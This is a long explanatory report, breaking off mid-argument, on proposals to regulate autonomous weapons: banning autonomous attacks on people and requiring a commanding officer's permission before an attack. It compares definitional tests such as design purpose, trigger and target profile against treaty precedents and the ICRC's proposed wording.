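# Banning weapons designed to kill people directly and requiring a commander's permission before attack

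## The two proposals and the weapons they concern

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human carrying out those steps. Such weapons need not contain artificial intelligence. Akimoto (2019) notes in *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)* that Germany used sound-homing torpedoes during the Second World War. A landmine also selects its own victim, in a crude way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, reported in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. It warned that these limits are loosening.

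Since 2014, governments have debated special rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts possible rules. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference extended the work by two years without opening negotiations on binding rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

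One proposed measure would ban or restrict autonomous weapons designed to kill people directly. Another would equip a weapon with software that blocks an attack until a commanding officer authorises it.

### One attack, from detection to firing

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. Military planners break such an attack into steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to strike, engage, and assess the result.

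A remotely operated drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, carries the camera and the missile, and people make the decisions. An operator studies the site on a screen, judges that it is a radar and that it belongs to the enemy, checks for civilians nearby, obtains whatever approval the mission requires and fires. Software may help at every step, but a person has chosen this particular radar before the missile is launched.

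The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, uses it as an example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. The weapon circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the weapon breaks off the attack.

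People made many decisions about the Harpy's attack before launch. They judged that hostile radars of certain types were lawful targets, compiled the signature library, set the confidence level required for a match, and chose the area. The library is an example of a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. After launch, nobody chose the individual radar. This is why the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

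Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who chooses the specific target, so the lack of a pilot on board does not by itself make a drone autonomous, nor does the ability to steer itself make a guided missile autonomous. The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew this line on 4 September 2026 in a United Nations session on the Group's working characterisation of these weapons. If the personnel behind an attack have picked out a group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, humans have made the selection. If they have named only a class of targets, and the system determines which members of the class to hit, the weapon falls within the characterisation.

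Before launch, a human can set the weapon's target profile, area and duration. After the weapon selects a target, a human can approve or refuse the strike before the weapon fires. If the communications link and time allow, a human can also watch the attack and call it off.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for these arrangements refers to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the definitions that most later writers repeat:

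- **Human in the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force by itself, under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction.

The first two are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the human does nothing. The attack goes ahead if the human is on the loop, but not if the human is in the loop.

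Some weapons do not fit neatly into one category. Akimoto lists the Reaper and a South Korean sentry gun as in the loop, and the Phalanx (a gun that defends ships against missiles), Israel's Iron Dome and the Harpy as on the loop. The Harpy is hard to place because it finds and matches its target by itself. A human is on its loop only if an operator can see what it is about to hit and stop it in time. Human Rights Watch anticipated such cases and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

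Official usage adds to the confusion. Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, equates this with "human out of the loop" and contrasts it with human-supervised weapons. But Human Rights Watch (2013) observed that the American category also includes human-supervised weapons. A rule about "autonomous weapons" would cover the Phalanx only on this broader reading. Drafters would do better to describe what the human must do than to rely on the loop terms.

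### The legal rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. The ICRC stresses that it covers every means of warfare, including those that use AI. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction means that attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships, are military objectives by nature. Others can become targets through their location, their purpose (the use an enemy intends for them) or their present use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The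 bus may be a lawful target when someone activates the weapon but a protected object by the time the weapon strikes.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula converts one into the other, so somebody has to weigh the particular target's military value against the people and buildings around it.

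Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is what they think it is, and to choose their weapons and methods with civilian safety in mind. They must verify the actual object, not just that its type is a lawful target. As Sari remarks in the Lieber Institute article, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the thing on the sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

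The law also protects soldiers who are out of the fight through wounds, sickness, surrender or capture. They are *hors de combat* (French for "out of combat"), and nobody may attack them. This protection can begin in an instant, as when a rifleman drops his rifle and raises both hands. A tank remains a military object whatever its crew intends, though its crew can surrender too. People are therefore much more difficult targets than radars for a weapon that matches sensor data to a profile, because whether an attack is lawful may depend on an intention or an injury that the sensors register poorly or not at all.

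### The first proposal: limit what the weapon may attack

Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), a working paper dated 22 March, contains an early official version of the first proposal. By then, states had talked for five years without agreeing on what a "lethal autonomous weapons system" was. Japan suggested concentrating on "weapons systems designed to directly kill human beings".

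Japan reached that phrase in two steps. It first argued that the rules should cover only lethal systems, because including non-lethal autonomous systems would make the rules so broad that states might evade them for the sake of national security, leaving them ineffective. It then had to decide what "lethal" meant. Japan thought offensive and defensive weapons could be difficult to tell apart. For example, the same missile battery can protect a city or support an advance. Japan therefore based the definition on what a weapon was designed to do, rather than on whether it was offensive or defensive.

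The argument about evasion is plausible, but it is a prediction about how governments behave, and Japan offered no cases to support it. Japan was warning only against including non-lethal systems. It did not argue that rules on autonomous anti-tank or anti-ship weapons would drive states to cheat. Those weapons also kill people, so a ban on weapons designed to kill people directly depends on the word "directly" to distinguish them.

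Japan's second condition was that any lethal weapon of this kind had to be under meaningful human control, for instance by being operated by someone with sufficient information about the system. Japan argued that such control provides a basis for holding someone responsible for what the weapon does and allows people to prevent or correct errors and malfunctions. Japan left for further discussion how much control was necessary and at what stage of a weapon's life.

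Together, these two conditions kept the rules narrow. Japan wanted the rules to apply only to weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous and without meaningful human control. It said it had no plan to build such weapons, but it intended to develop autonomous systems under human control, which it expected to save manpower. It also wanted no restriction on the highly automated systems already in service. It did not call for an immediate treaty because it judged that views were too far apart and that an agreed outcome document was more realistic.

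Domestic politics helps to explain the caution. Akimoto writes that members of parliament from both ruling and opposition parties wanted legal limits, while the government worried about losing ground in robotics and AI. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, had argued that a country with a shrinking population needed AI-equipped defences.

Others have since proposed banning this category of weapon. Here, an anti-personnel autonomous weapon means an autonomous weapon system designed or used to attack people rather than objects. The definition includes use because one based on design alone would miss a weapon built to attack trucks but used against infantry. The ICRC has proposed treaty language that would ban both the design and the use of autonomous weapons to attack people. The American naval engineer John Canning drew a similar distinction before Japan's paper, suggesting that machines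 should target other machines and leave the targeting of people to humans.

Such a ban is stricter than Japan's approach, under which a weapon built to kill people could be exempt from the rules if its users kept meaningful human control. A government might claim that a commander keeps such control by setting the area and the time limit. Under the ban, that commander still could not send out a weapon that finds its own human targets.

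### The second proposal: limit who may start the attack

In its simplest form, the second proposal is that the weapon cannot fire until an authorised commanding officer approves the attack. Software inside the weapon, called a command-permission program, enforces this. The permission consists of the officer's recorded approval and its limits on target, place, time and number of attacks.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe five levels of human control over attacks, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a human selects the target and initiates the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve before the attack. At the fourth, the human can only override and abort, and at the fifth the human has no part. The simple version of the second proposal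 is at the third level, but it also requires the human to be an officer with the authority to order the attack.

The program would add one step to the Harpy's attack. After matching a signal to its library, the weapon would wait while an officer received the location and sensor data and approved or refused the attack. If no answer came, the weapon would not dive.

This would be a new obligation, at least for the United States. American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does, as War on the Rocks has explained. The Pentagon requires two extra senior reviews for some kinds of autonomous weapon, one before the weapon enters the acquisition process and another before its use. These reviews concern the weapon as a whole and do not require an officer to approve individual strikes.

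Requiring a commander's permission before attack is legally attractive because the commander decides when there is a specific target to assess. Before launch, nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet detected, or weigh the harm to people near it. Sari accepts in the Lieber Institute article that returning control to an operator before engagement is one way to meet the legal duties to make these checks, but calls it operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. That seems right for a ship defending itself against a missile seconds away, but is much less obvious when the target is a parked vehicle. An officer who sees only what the machine has selected may also approve it without checking enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

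The ban and the permission requirement overlap only partly. The Phalanx shoots at missiles, so the ban would not cover it, but under the permission requirement an officer would have to approve before it could fire. A sentry gun that targets people and waits for an officer to approve each one meets the permission requirement. It also falls outside the ban, because a weapon that needs a human decision for every target is not autonomous in the sense used here. If the officer instead gave permission to fire on anyone who entered a valley during the next hour, the software would let the gun fire on people whom no human had picked out, which only the ban would prohibit.

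## Defining a weapon designed to kill people directly

Nearly every weapon can kill people, including most weapons built to destroy machines. A ban on weapons that kill people "directly" therefore needs a test that separates a sentry gun posted to shoot intruders from an anti-tank drone that kills a tank's crew. Drafters can base the test on the designer's purpose, what triggers the weapon, its target profile, how soldiers use it, or its likely effect. All five criteria give the same answer for a sentry gun, but they give different answers for a weapon that homes on mobile phones.

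Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's draft of 18 December, a weapon can count as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) even if soldiers can use it without loss of life, for example to destroy objects. The Harpy would qualify even when it dives on a radar with nobody near it. The word "lethal" in the Group's title therefore does not single out weapons designed to kill people. This broad definition suits general rules on autonomous weapons, but a state that wants to ban the ones that attack people has to define them separately.

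The ICRC attempted a definition in August 2026 with its proposed paragraph 35 bis. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that people set off by their presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. Part of the wording comes from the landmine treaty. Its drafters faced much the same problem, as had the drafters of the rules on exploding bullets and blinding lasers.

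### The designer's purpose

The oldest of these agreements defined the weapons it banned without referring to their purpose. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a note on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, the Russian military invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hard surfaces, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded on soft surfaces, such as a human body. Russia did not want to use this version or let anyone else use it. In the resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, governments gave up every projectile under 400 grammes that was explosive or carried fulminating or inflammable substances.

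Anyone could apply that limit by weighing a bullet, but it didn't distinguish bullets meant for wagons from those meant for people. States have since adopted a different rule. According to the ICRC, customary law now prohibits the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body, while explosive ammunition against armour remains lawful.

There is nothing comparable to weigh in an autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2024), a British organisation that works on weapons law, points out that an armed drone is part of an autonomous weapon system if a separate computer and sensors direct its fire, but not if an operator directs the same drone against a specific target.

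The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defined the banned weapons by their purpose. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked in the ICRC's legal division, describes the negotiations in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and these could blind people by accident, so delegates wanted to ban only lasers meant to blind. The United States proposed the words "specifically designed" and said they would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French thought "specifically" meant exclusively, and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and the final text explicitly covers lasers designed to blind as their sole combat function or as one of several.

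Drafters of a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons should copy that phrase. Without it, a manufacturer could escape the ban by giving a drone that hunts people a second function, such as attacking trucks.

A purpose test lets states ban a weapon before anyone has fired it, but purpose can be hard to prove. Two portable lasers were close to production and sale in 1995. The sales leaflet for one, from the Chinese company Norinco, listed injuring an enemy soldier's eyes among its major applications. The other, an American device that fitted on a rifle, had the stated objective of jamming and suppressing optical equipment, yet it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. A leaflet like Norinco's makes purpose easy to prove, but the next company will describe its product more carefully.

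### What triggers the weapon

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by both its purpose and the physical event that triggers it. The mine must be one that kills, wounds or disables people, and it must be "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

A mine that a soldier fires by command falls outside this definition because the victim's presence does not explode it, so the treaty needs no separate exception for such mines. Some devices can be set off by either a soldier or a victim. The treaty allows the American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, when a soldier fires it with a switch, but bans it when a tripwire sets it off.

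Anti-vehicle mines also remain lawful, although they kill drivers and passengers. The treaty describes them as mines designed to be set off by a vehicle "as opposed to a person". They may carry an anti-handling device, which detonates the mine when somebody tampers with it. The drafters accepted that a person would set off the mine in that case.

Richard Moyes observes in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) that the treaty does not explain the words "designed to be". In practice, the design may be just a spring that responds to pressure. Moyes gives indicative thresholds of 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kg for an anti-vehicle mine, so a small child, a goat or a truck could each set off the anti-personnel mine.

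A trigger test is attractive because an examiner can put something in front of the weapon and see whether it fires, without having to establish what the designer intended. It works well for mines and for guns with motion detectors. But a manufacturer could evade it by building a weapon that senses something people carry. For example, the maker of a drone that seeks phones can argue that it is triggered by a radio signal rather than a person. The test is also vague for a weapon with a camera, because the camera captures people, trees and vehicles all the time, and what matters is which of them the software treats as a target.

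### The target profile

Every weapon that finds its own targets needs a target profile, which may be a weight, a heat shape, the sound of a ship or a radar signature. Article 36 stresses that the profile and the intended targets never match perfectly. If a commander wants to hit armoured vehicles and the weapon detects engine heat, civilian cars fit the profile too. A narrower profile reduces such mistakes but excludes some intended targets.

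Under a profile test, a weapon is anti-personnel if the pattern it attacks represents a person. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) spoke of "machine encoded representations of people" in the Article 36 podcast *Machines not targeting people*. These might be as crude as the heat shape of any human body, or detailed enough to identify one individual or group by biometrics. The test therefore covers a weapon that supposedly attacks only armed men as well as one that attacks everyone, so a state could not avoid it by claiming that its software tells soldiers from civilians.

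Engineers might try to avoid the ban by training a recognition system on rifles, helmets or backpack radios and calling each of these an object. A machine-learning system may have no readable description of its target profile, so an examiner would have to show it many scenes and see what it selects. Even that test is unreliable if the weapon can alter its profile after launch. This is one reason Article 36 wants to ban weapons that change the conditions under which they apply force. Under a milder safeguard in the GGE's December draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

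### How soldiers use it and whom it kills

Soldiers can change a weapon's settings. Suppose a drone is set to attack warm objects above a minimum size, such as trucks. If a unit lowers that minimum far enough, the drone will also attack infantry. A test based on how the weapon is used covers that unit, whatever the manufacturer intended.

However, it does little before an attack, because a state could build, store and sell people-hunting drones as long as nobody used them. After an attack, the facts may be in dispute. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 United Nations report linked to attacks on convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out precision strikes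 with the drone.

Whether a weapon passes a use test can also depend on a setting. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can technically fire on people without human intervention. Minor and colleagues discussed an engineer's account that the makers added a human step before firing because customers feared the gun would make mistakes. The gun passes the test while an army keeps that step, but it could fail the next day if the army removed it.

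The remaining test is the weapon's likely effect. Sweden proposed a version of this test for lasers, which would have banned their use against people with the "intention or expected result" of seriously damaging eyesight. An effect test is difficult to evade by relabelling, because it covers a weapon likely to kill people however its software classifies the targets. But it also covers most anti-tank and anti-ship weapons, and whether it covers a radar-seeking munition would depend on where the radar's crew were. A test limited to killing would also leave out an autonomous weapon that stuns or maims.

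Drafters could try to fix this with a number, such as a minimum probability of death. Some negotiators of the ban on blinding lasers similarly wanted a figure for blindness so that they could establish violations, and the candidates were visual acuity of 20/200 or 20/400. An eye specialist told them that acuity measures blur, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. According to Doswald-Beck, delegates knew the scale was unsuitable but kept it because no other internationally recognised measure existed.

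### The ICRC's proposed wording

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the GGE, recommended banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons directly as opposed to against objects". This wording states the aim clearly but does not define "directly". The more technical formula, which refers to triggers and profiles, appeared in the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* of March 2024, and paragraph 35 bis follows it closely.

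The 2024 version would have made it illegal to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use the weapons, while paragraph 35 bis has only "develop and use". A government that bought such weapons abroad might argue that it had not developed them, and that the word "and" limits the ban to governments that do both. Changing "and" to "or" would remove that argument, but buying and storing the weapons would still be allowed. The GGE's December draft prohibits acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons, but only those that cannot comply with IHL, and a government with a drone designed to hunt people will presumably insist that its drone can comply.

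A treaty that prohibits fewer activities may be easier to negotiate. Ten states wanted the laser protocol to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The final protocol bans use and transfer. The Mine Ban Treaty goes much further and also forbids helping anyone else to do what it prohibits.

The words "designed or used" mean that either design or use is enough. An unsold sentry gun falls under the paragraph because of its design, and the truck-hunting drone with the lowered size limit does because of its use. The prohibition applies "in all circumstances", so human control does not exempt a weapon. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, takes the same position.

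"Presence, proximity or contact" comes almost unchanged from the Mine Ban Treaty, but the ICRC left out the treaty's sentence about anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC regards mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons. If the GGE's definition includes such mines, paragraph 35 bis, read literally, would prohibit an anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device, which the Mine Ban Treaty expressly allows. It would also ban anti-personnel mines for countries that never joined that treaty or have left it.

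Whether the definition includes mines is debatable. The definition in the GGE's December draft covers only weapons that "identify" their target, which a pressure plate arguably does not do. The draft also leaves room to exclude certain types of system. A sentence preserving the existing rules on mines would avoid the dispute.

The last part of the paragraph covers any weapon with a target profile that "otherwise represents" one or more persons, regardless of what the designer intended or how anyone uses the weapon. It does not require a death, so it would apply to an autonomous stun gun, which makes it broader than the phrase "designed to kill people directly". This breadth is deliberate, because the ICRC worries about such weapons spreading to law enforcement. The proposal does not define "represents", but two of the cases below depend on that word.

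### Eight weapons under each test

The table assumes that each weapon attacks without a human approving the individual target. "Yes" means that the test classifies the weapon as anti-personnel.

| Weapon | Designer's purpose | Trigger | Target profile | Use | Likely effect | Paragraph 35 bis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun that fires on intruders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
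| Radar-seeking munition | No | No | No | No | Only if people are at the radar | No |
| Drone that attacks crewed tanks | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drone that attacks any vehicle | Unclear | No | No | Yes, if sent to kill the occupants | Yes | No |
| Missile-defence gun | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weapon that homes on a person's phone | Yes, if the maker admits it | No | Yes, if the phone stands for its carrier | Yes | Yes | Probably |
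| Quadcopter that recognises and attacks people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone with a "person" category that an update can switch on | Depends on the maker's plans | Only once on | Yes, if dormant profiles count | Only once on | Only once on | Yes once on, arguable before |

The example of the missile-defence gun should reassure governments that worry about protecting their ships and bases. Article 36 supports a ban on targeting people but still considers Iron Dome and similar systems acceptable, because they attack weapons and their users can control where and for how long they operate.

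### Vehicles with people inside

Crewed tanks pose a problem for anyone who bases the ban on harm to the victims, because attacking a tank can kill its crew just as attacking a rifleman can kill him. Minor and colleagues nevertheless exclude vehicles and buildings from the ban on targeting people and want other rules to cover them. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly excludes anti-vehicle mines.

One of Doswald-Beck's examples suggests a principled way to draw the line. The laser protocol does not prohibit incidental blindness from lasers that soldiers use against optical equipment. But a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them undamaged and blinds the person looking through them, and Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call such blindness incidental. By the same reasoning, a useful test for autonomous weapons is whether the attack would still be worth making if nobody were there. An empty tank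 is still worth destroying, but a phone lying in a ditch is not. A weapon that homes in on phones is therefore attacking the people who carry them, and "represents" should be read to include it.

The question does not settle cases such as a portable radio jammer, which has military value by itself but is often worn on a soldier's back. If the purpose of the ban is to keep machines from selecting people, targeting such equipment while someone is wearing it should probably count as targeting a person, though armed forces that worry about jammers will dislike that rule.

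Attacks on occupied vehicles can also fall under the trigger test. A drone might watch a parked car and attack only when somebody gets in. Paragraph 35 bis would cover that drone because the person's presence triggers the attack, even though the car is the object it hits. An examiner could test for this by showing the system the same vehicle empty and occupied. The examiner should also test motorcycles this way, because a rider makes up much of the shape and heat that a sensor detects.

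A larger gap is that paragraph 35 bis does not cover the drone that attacks any vehicle. Its target profile represents a vehicle, and an empty one would match, as would ambulances, tractors and family cars. The paragraph does not apply even if a commander sends the drone out to kill passengers. In a related example from the ICRC, an autonomous weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

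The ICRC's answer is a companion rule, paragraph 36(b) bis, that would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. They could still be used against tanks and armoured personnel carriers, but not ordinary cars and trucks. The GGE's December draft contained a similar rule for states to restrict use to "military objects". Read literally, this would also have discouraged autonomous attacks on people, since people are not objects. By July 2026 the restriction was no longer in the draft, and the ICRC was asking for its return. The restriction matters more as the technology improves. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to a wider range of targets and environments.

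### Software updates

A drone might be sold with software that recognises tanks, trucks and radars, and that also contains a "person" category, which is switched off. The maker calls it an anti-vehicle weapon, but a customer could install an update that switches that category on and use the drone to attack people the same day.

Russia's wagon bullet went through a similar change in 1867, but that required manufacturing new bullets, whereas software can convert a whole fleet without anyone touching the hardware. Canada's legislation on mines offers a partial remedy. Its definition, published by the Department of Justice Canada, uses "designed, altered or intended" where the treaty uses only "designed". If the ban included "altered", an update that enables attacks on people would make a drone a prohibited weapon, whatever its original design. The ICRC already holds that a state must repeat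 its legal review when a software change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, but the review only helps if a rule prohibits what the reviewers find.

The dormant category needs additional wording. Under the laser protocol's model, attacking people would be one of the drone's combat functions even if that function was off at delivery. Paragraph 35 bis could also cover the drone, since it has a profile that represents persons, but a manufacturer would reply that a pattern is not a *target* profile if the weapon does not currently attack it. The drafters could settle this by specifying that every target profile stored in the weapon or supplied for it counts, whether or not it is active.

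The ban should not cover every drone that is *capable* of attacking people. Almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor could run software that recognises people, so a capability test would include weapons that nobody intends to use this way. Canada's definition does use "capable of", but to describe the injury a mine can cause. The ban would be better applied to writing or supplying the "person" profile, which the text should treat as developing the weapon. Otherwise one company could sell the aircraft, another the recognition software, and both could deny having built anything prohibited. The GGE's characterisation of a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of components is useful here because it covers the assembled system.

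Wording alone will not solve the harder problem of software that recognises people in order to spare them. A responsible designer may want an anti-tank drone to recognise people so that it can break off an attack when civilians are near. That software is not a target profile, but it would become one if somebody changed the instruction from "abort" to "attack", and the change could be tiny. Banning all such recognition would remove a useful protection for civilians, but permitting it leaves most of a weapon for attacking people in place, so somebody will have to inspect how the software uses what it recognises.

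### The test that holds up best

The target-profile test handles these cases best, provided that it covers inactive profiles and objects used as proxies for the people carrying them. The use test is also needed to cover soldiers who loosen the settings. A workable definition might be that an autonomous weapon system is anti-personnel if any target profile stored in it or supplied for it represents a person, including through something the person wears or carries, or if anyone alters or uses it so that people trigger an attack.

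Under such a definition, the ordinary law of war still governs harm to the tank crew, people inside buildings, and bystanders near a lawful target. Passengers in ordinary vehicles depend for protection on the companion rule about military objectives by nature.

The ban also applies only to autonomous weapons, and a government may deny that its weapon is autonomous before anyone examines the target profile. Under the Pentagon directive that Just Security discusses, a weapon that can engage only individual targets or specific groups selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous. A government could therefore say that its drones were attacking "the platoon at the farm" and that the ban did not apply. Such a claim can become weak, as in the article's example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the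 tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Soldiers on foot scatter more easily than tanks and are harder to tell from everyone else. A drafter should therefore specify that an operator's selection of a group lapses once the weapon has to search for the group's members.

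## Deciding whether to ban autonomous attacks on people

Once negotiators can tell an anti-personnel autonomous weapon from other weapons, they have to decide whether and how to regulate it. They could ban autonomous attacks on people, as the ICRC proposes. They could restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military objectives by nature, which would also protect people in ordinary cars and trucks. They could ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, as the GGE's December draft did. Or they could add no rule and rely on existing IHL.

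IHL would still apply under every option, so "allowed" in this table means only that the new rule would not prohibit the weapon.

| Option | Drone that hunts infantry | Drone that attacks tanks | Drone that attacks any truck | Missile-defence gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban autonomous attacks on people | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Restrict to military objectives by nature | Prohibited, if the rule permits only objects as targets | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
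| Ban only weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Each state judges | Each state judges | Each state judges | Each state judges |
| No new rule | Each state judges | Each state judges | Each state judges | Each state judges |

The last two rows match because IHL already prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argued in *Out of the Loop* that customary law would make some autonomous weapons illegal whatever a treaty said. Repeating this prohibition in a treaty would add little unless the text named examples.

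The second row has a condition because military lawyers sometimes call people "military objectives" too. A drafter who wants this option to protect soldiers on foot should write "objects that are military objectives by nature".

### Canning's proposal: let machines target machines

John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed in 2006, before campaigners did, that only humans should decide to attack people. He saw this as a way to field more armed robots. His paper, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, started from the practice of keeping an operator in the weapons-release loop so that no machine would kill someone by accident. This left an operator "welded" to each armed system, which Canning called a "performance- and cost-killer" for any force that wanted large numbers of them.

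If every drone needs its own operator, 500 drones in the air need 500 trained people on duty, and more to relieve them. Mass production makes drones cheaper but doesn't reduce the wage bill. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that a single Predator drone took at least 55 people to operate. That figure overstates the possible saving, since an autonomous drone would still need technicians and intelligence analysts.

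Canning's solution was to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". An unmanned system would attack weapons by itself. If commanders needed to kill a person, for example to disable the enemy's command structure, an operator would take control and make the decision. A "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch the system between the two modes.

The machine would use its sensors to find a soldier's rifle and recognise it as a weapon. It would then warn the soldier, perhaps through a long-range loudspeaker, that it was about to destroy the rifle. If the warning failed, it could use a non-lethal device to drive the soldier away from the rifle. Finally, it would fire at the rifle. Canning accepted that this would kill anyone still using it, though anyone who had already dropped it would live.

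Canning did not think the law required autonomous weapons to target weapons rather than people. He quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who saw no legal difference between targeting the person holding a gun and targeting the gun. Canning chose this limit because he expected it to overcome political and legal objections. He also pointed to precedents that, he wrote, target "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", such as the Phalanx, the Patriot air-defence missile and the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo at submarines.

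The comparison is convincing for a missile in flight but much weaker for a rifle, because a shot that destroys a rifle in someone's hands will probably kill or maim that person. A wounded soldier lying on a rifle cannot abandon it, and a farmer with a shotgun may not understand the warning. Canning also wanted the machines to defend themselves by destroying the source of incoming fire, which will often be a person.

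Under the target-profile test, a machine that shoots at rifles while people are holding them is an anti-personnel weapon. Canning's plan would comply with a ban if the machine waited until the rifle was on the ground. The machine would then be less useful in a firefight, but it could still attack tanks, missiles and radars without an operator for each one, which would provide most of his savings.

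### The case for a ban

The argument for banning autonomous attacks on people has five premises:

1. A weapon that matches people to a profile will too often fail to recognise civilians and soldiers who are surrendering or wounded.
2. A machine that selects and kills a person violates that person's dignity, even if the person is a lawful target.
3. Target profiles of people will be biased against some groups.
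4. Police forces will adopt these weapons, and armed groups will obtain them.
5. Rules that leave each government to judge its own weapons will not prevent these harms.

The conclusion is that states should ban such attacks altogether. Someone who accepts only the second and fifth premises could still support a ban.

A heat sensor shows the problem of recognition most clearly, because a wounded rifleman is as warm as a healthy one. A drone with a camera might learn to spot raised hands, but a soldier may be too badly hurt to raise them, or may not know how to surrender to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes a similar danger in policing, where a robot may mistake a person's fear of it for a threat.

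The usual reply is that these are limits of current technology. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, summarises the argument that autonomous weapons might eventually outperform people, partly because a machine need not protect itself and can hold its fire when unsure. Recent progress in AI makes this more plausible than it was when the debate began. Still, the prospect of better weapons is a poor reason to field one before realistic tests show that it recognises surrender and injury. Those test results would be a reason to lift a ban.

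The argument from dignity applies even if sensors improve. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points and that a machine kills without understanding what a life is worth. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, compares such killing to the slaughter of cattle by robots. She holds that a person must be present when someone decides to take a human life, and that even a bad human decision respects the victim more than a machine's imitation of compassion does.

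Critics answer that dignity is a vague concept, that human soldiers often treat their victims without it, and that victims may not care who or what kills them. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the wider assumption that killing by machines is unacceptable because machines are not human. Artillery also poses a problem for the dignity argument, since a gun crew may shell a trench without seeing the men in it. A defender of the ban can reply that somebody chose to shell that trench, while an autonomous drone attacks a man nobody chose. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether this difference matters morally.

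Bias could enter a target profile through its designers' assumptions or the data used to train it. Human Rights Watch worries particularly about bias against people of colour and people with disabilities, and about different effects on men and women. For instance, a profile built from images of past fighters might classify any young man in a conflict zone as a likely fighter. O'Connell imagines a weapon that is programmed to attack members of ISIS but learns to attack Iranian protesters, because Iran's government also calls them terrorists and keeps them under surveillance. Her example requires a weapon that keeps learning after launch, and a narrower rule could prohibit such weapons.

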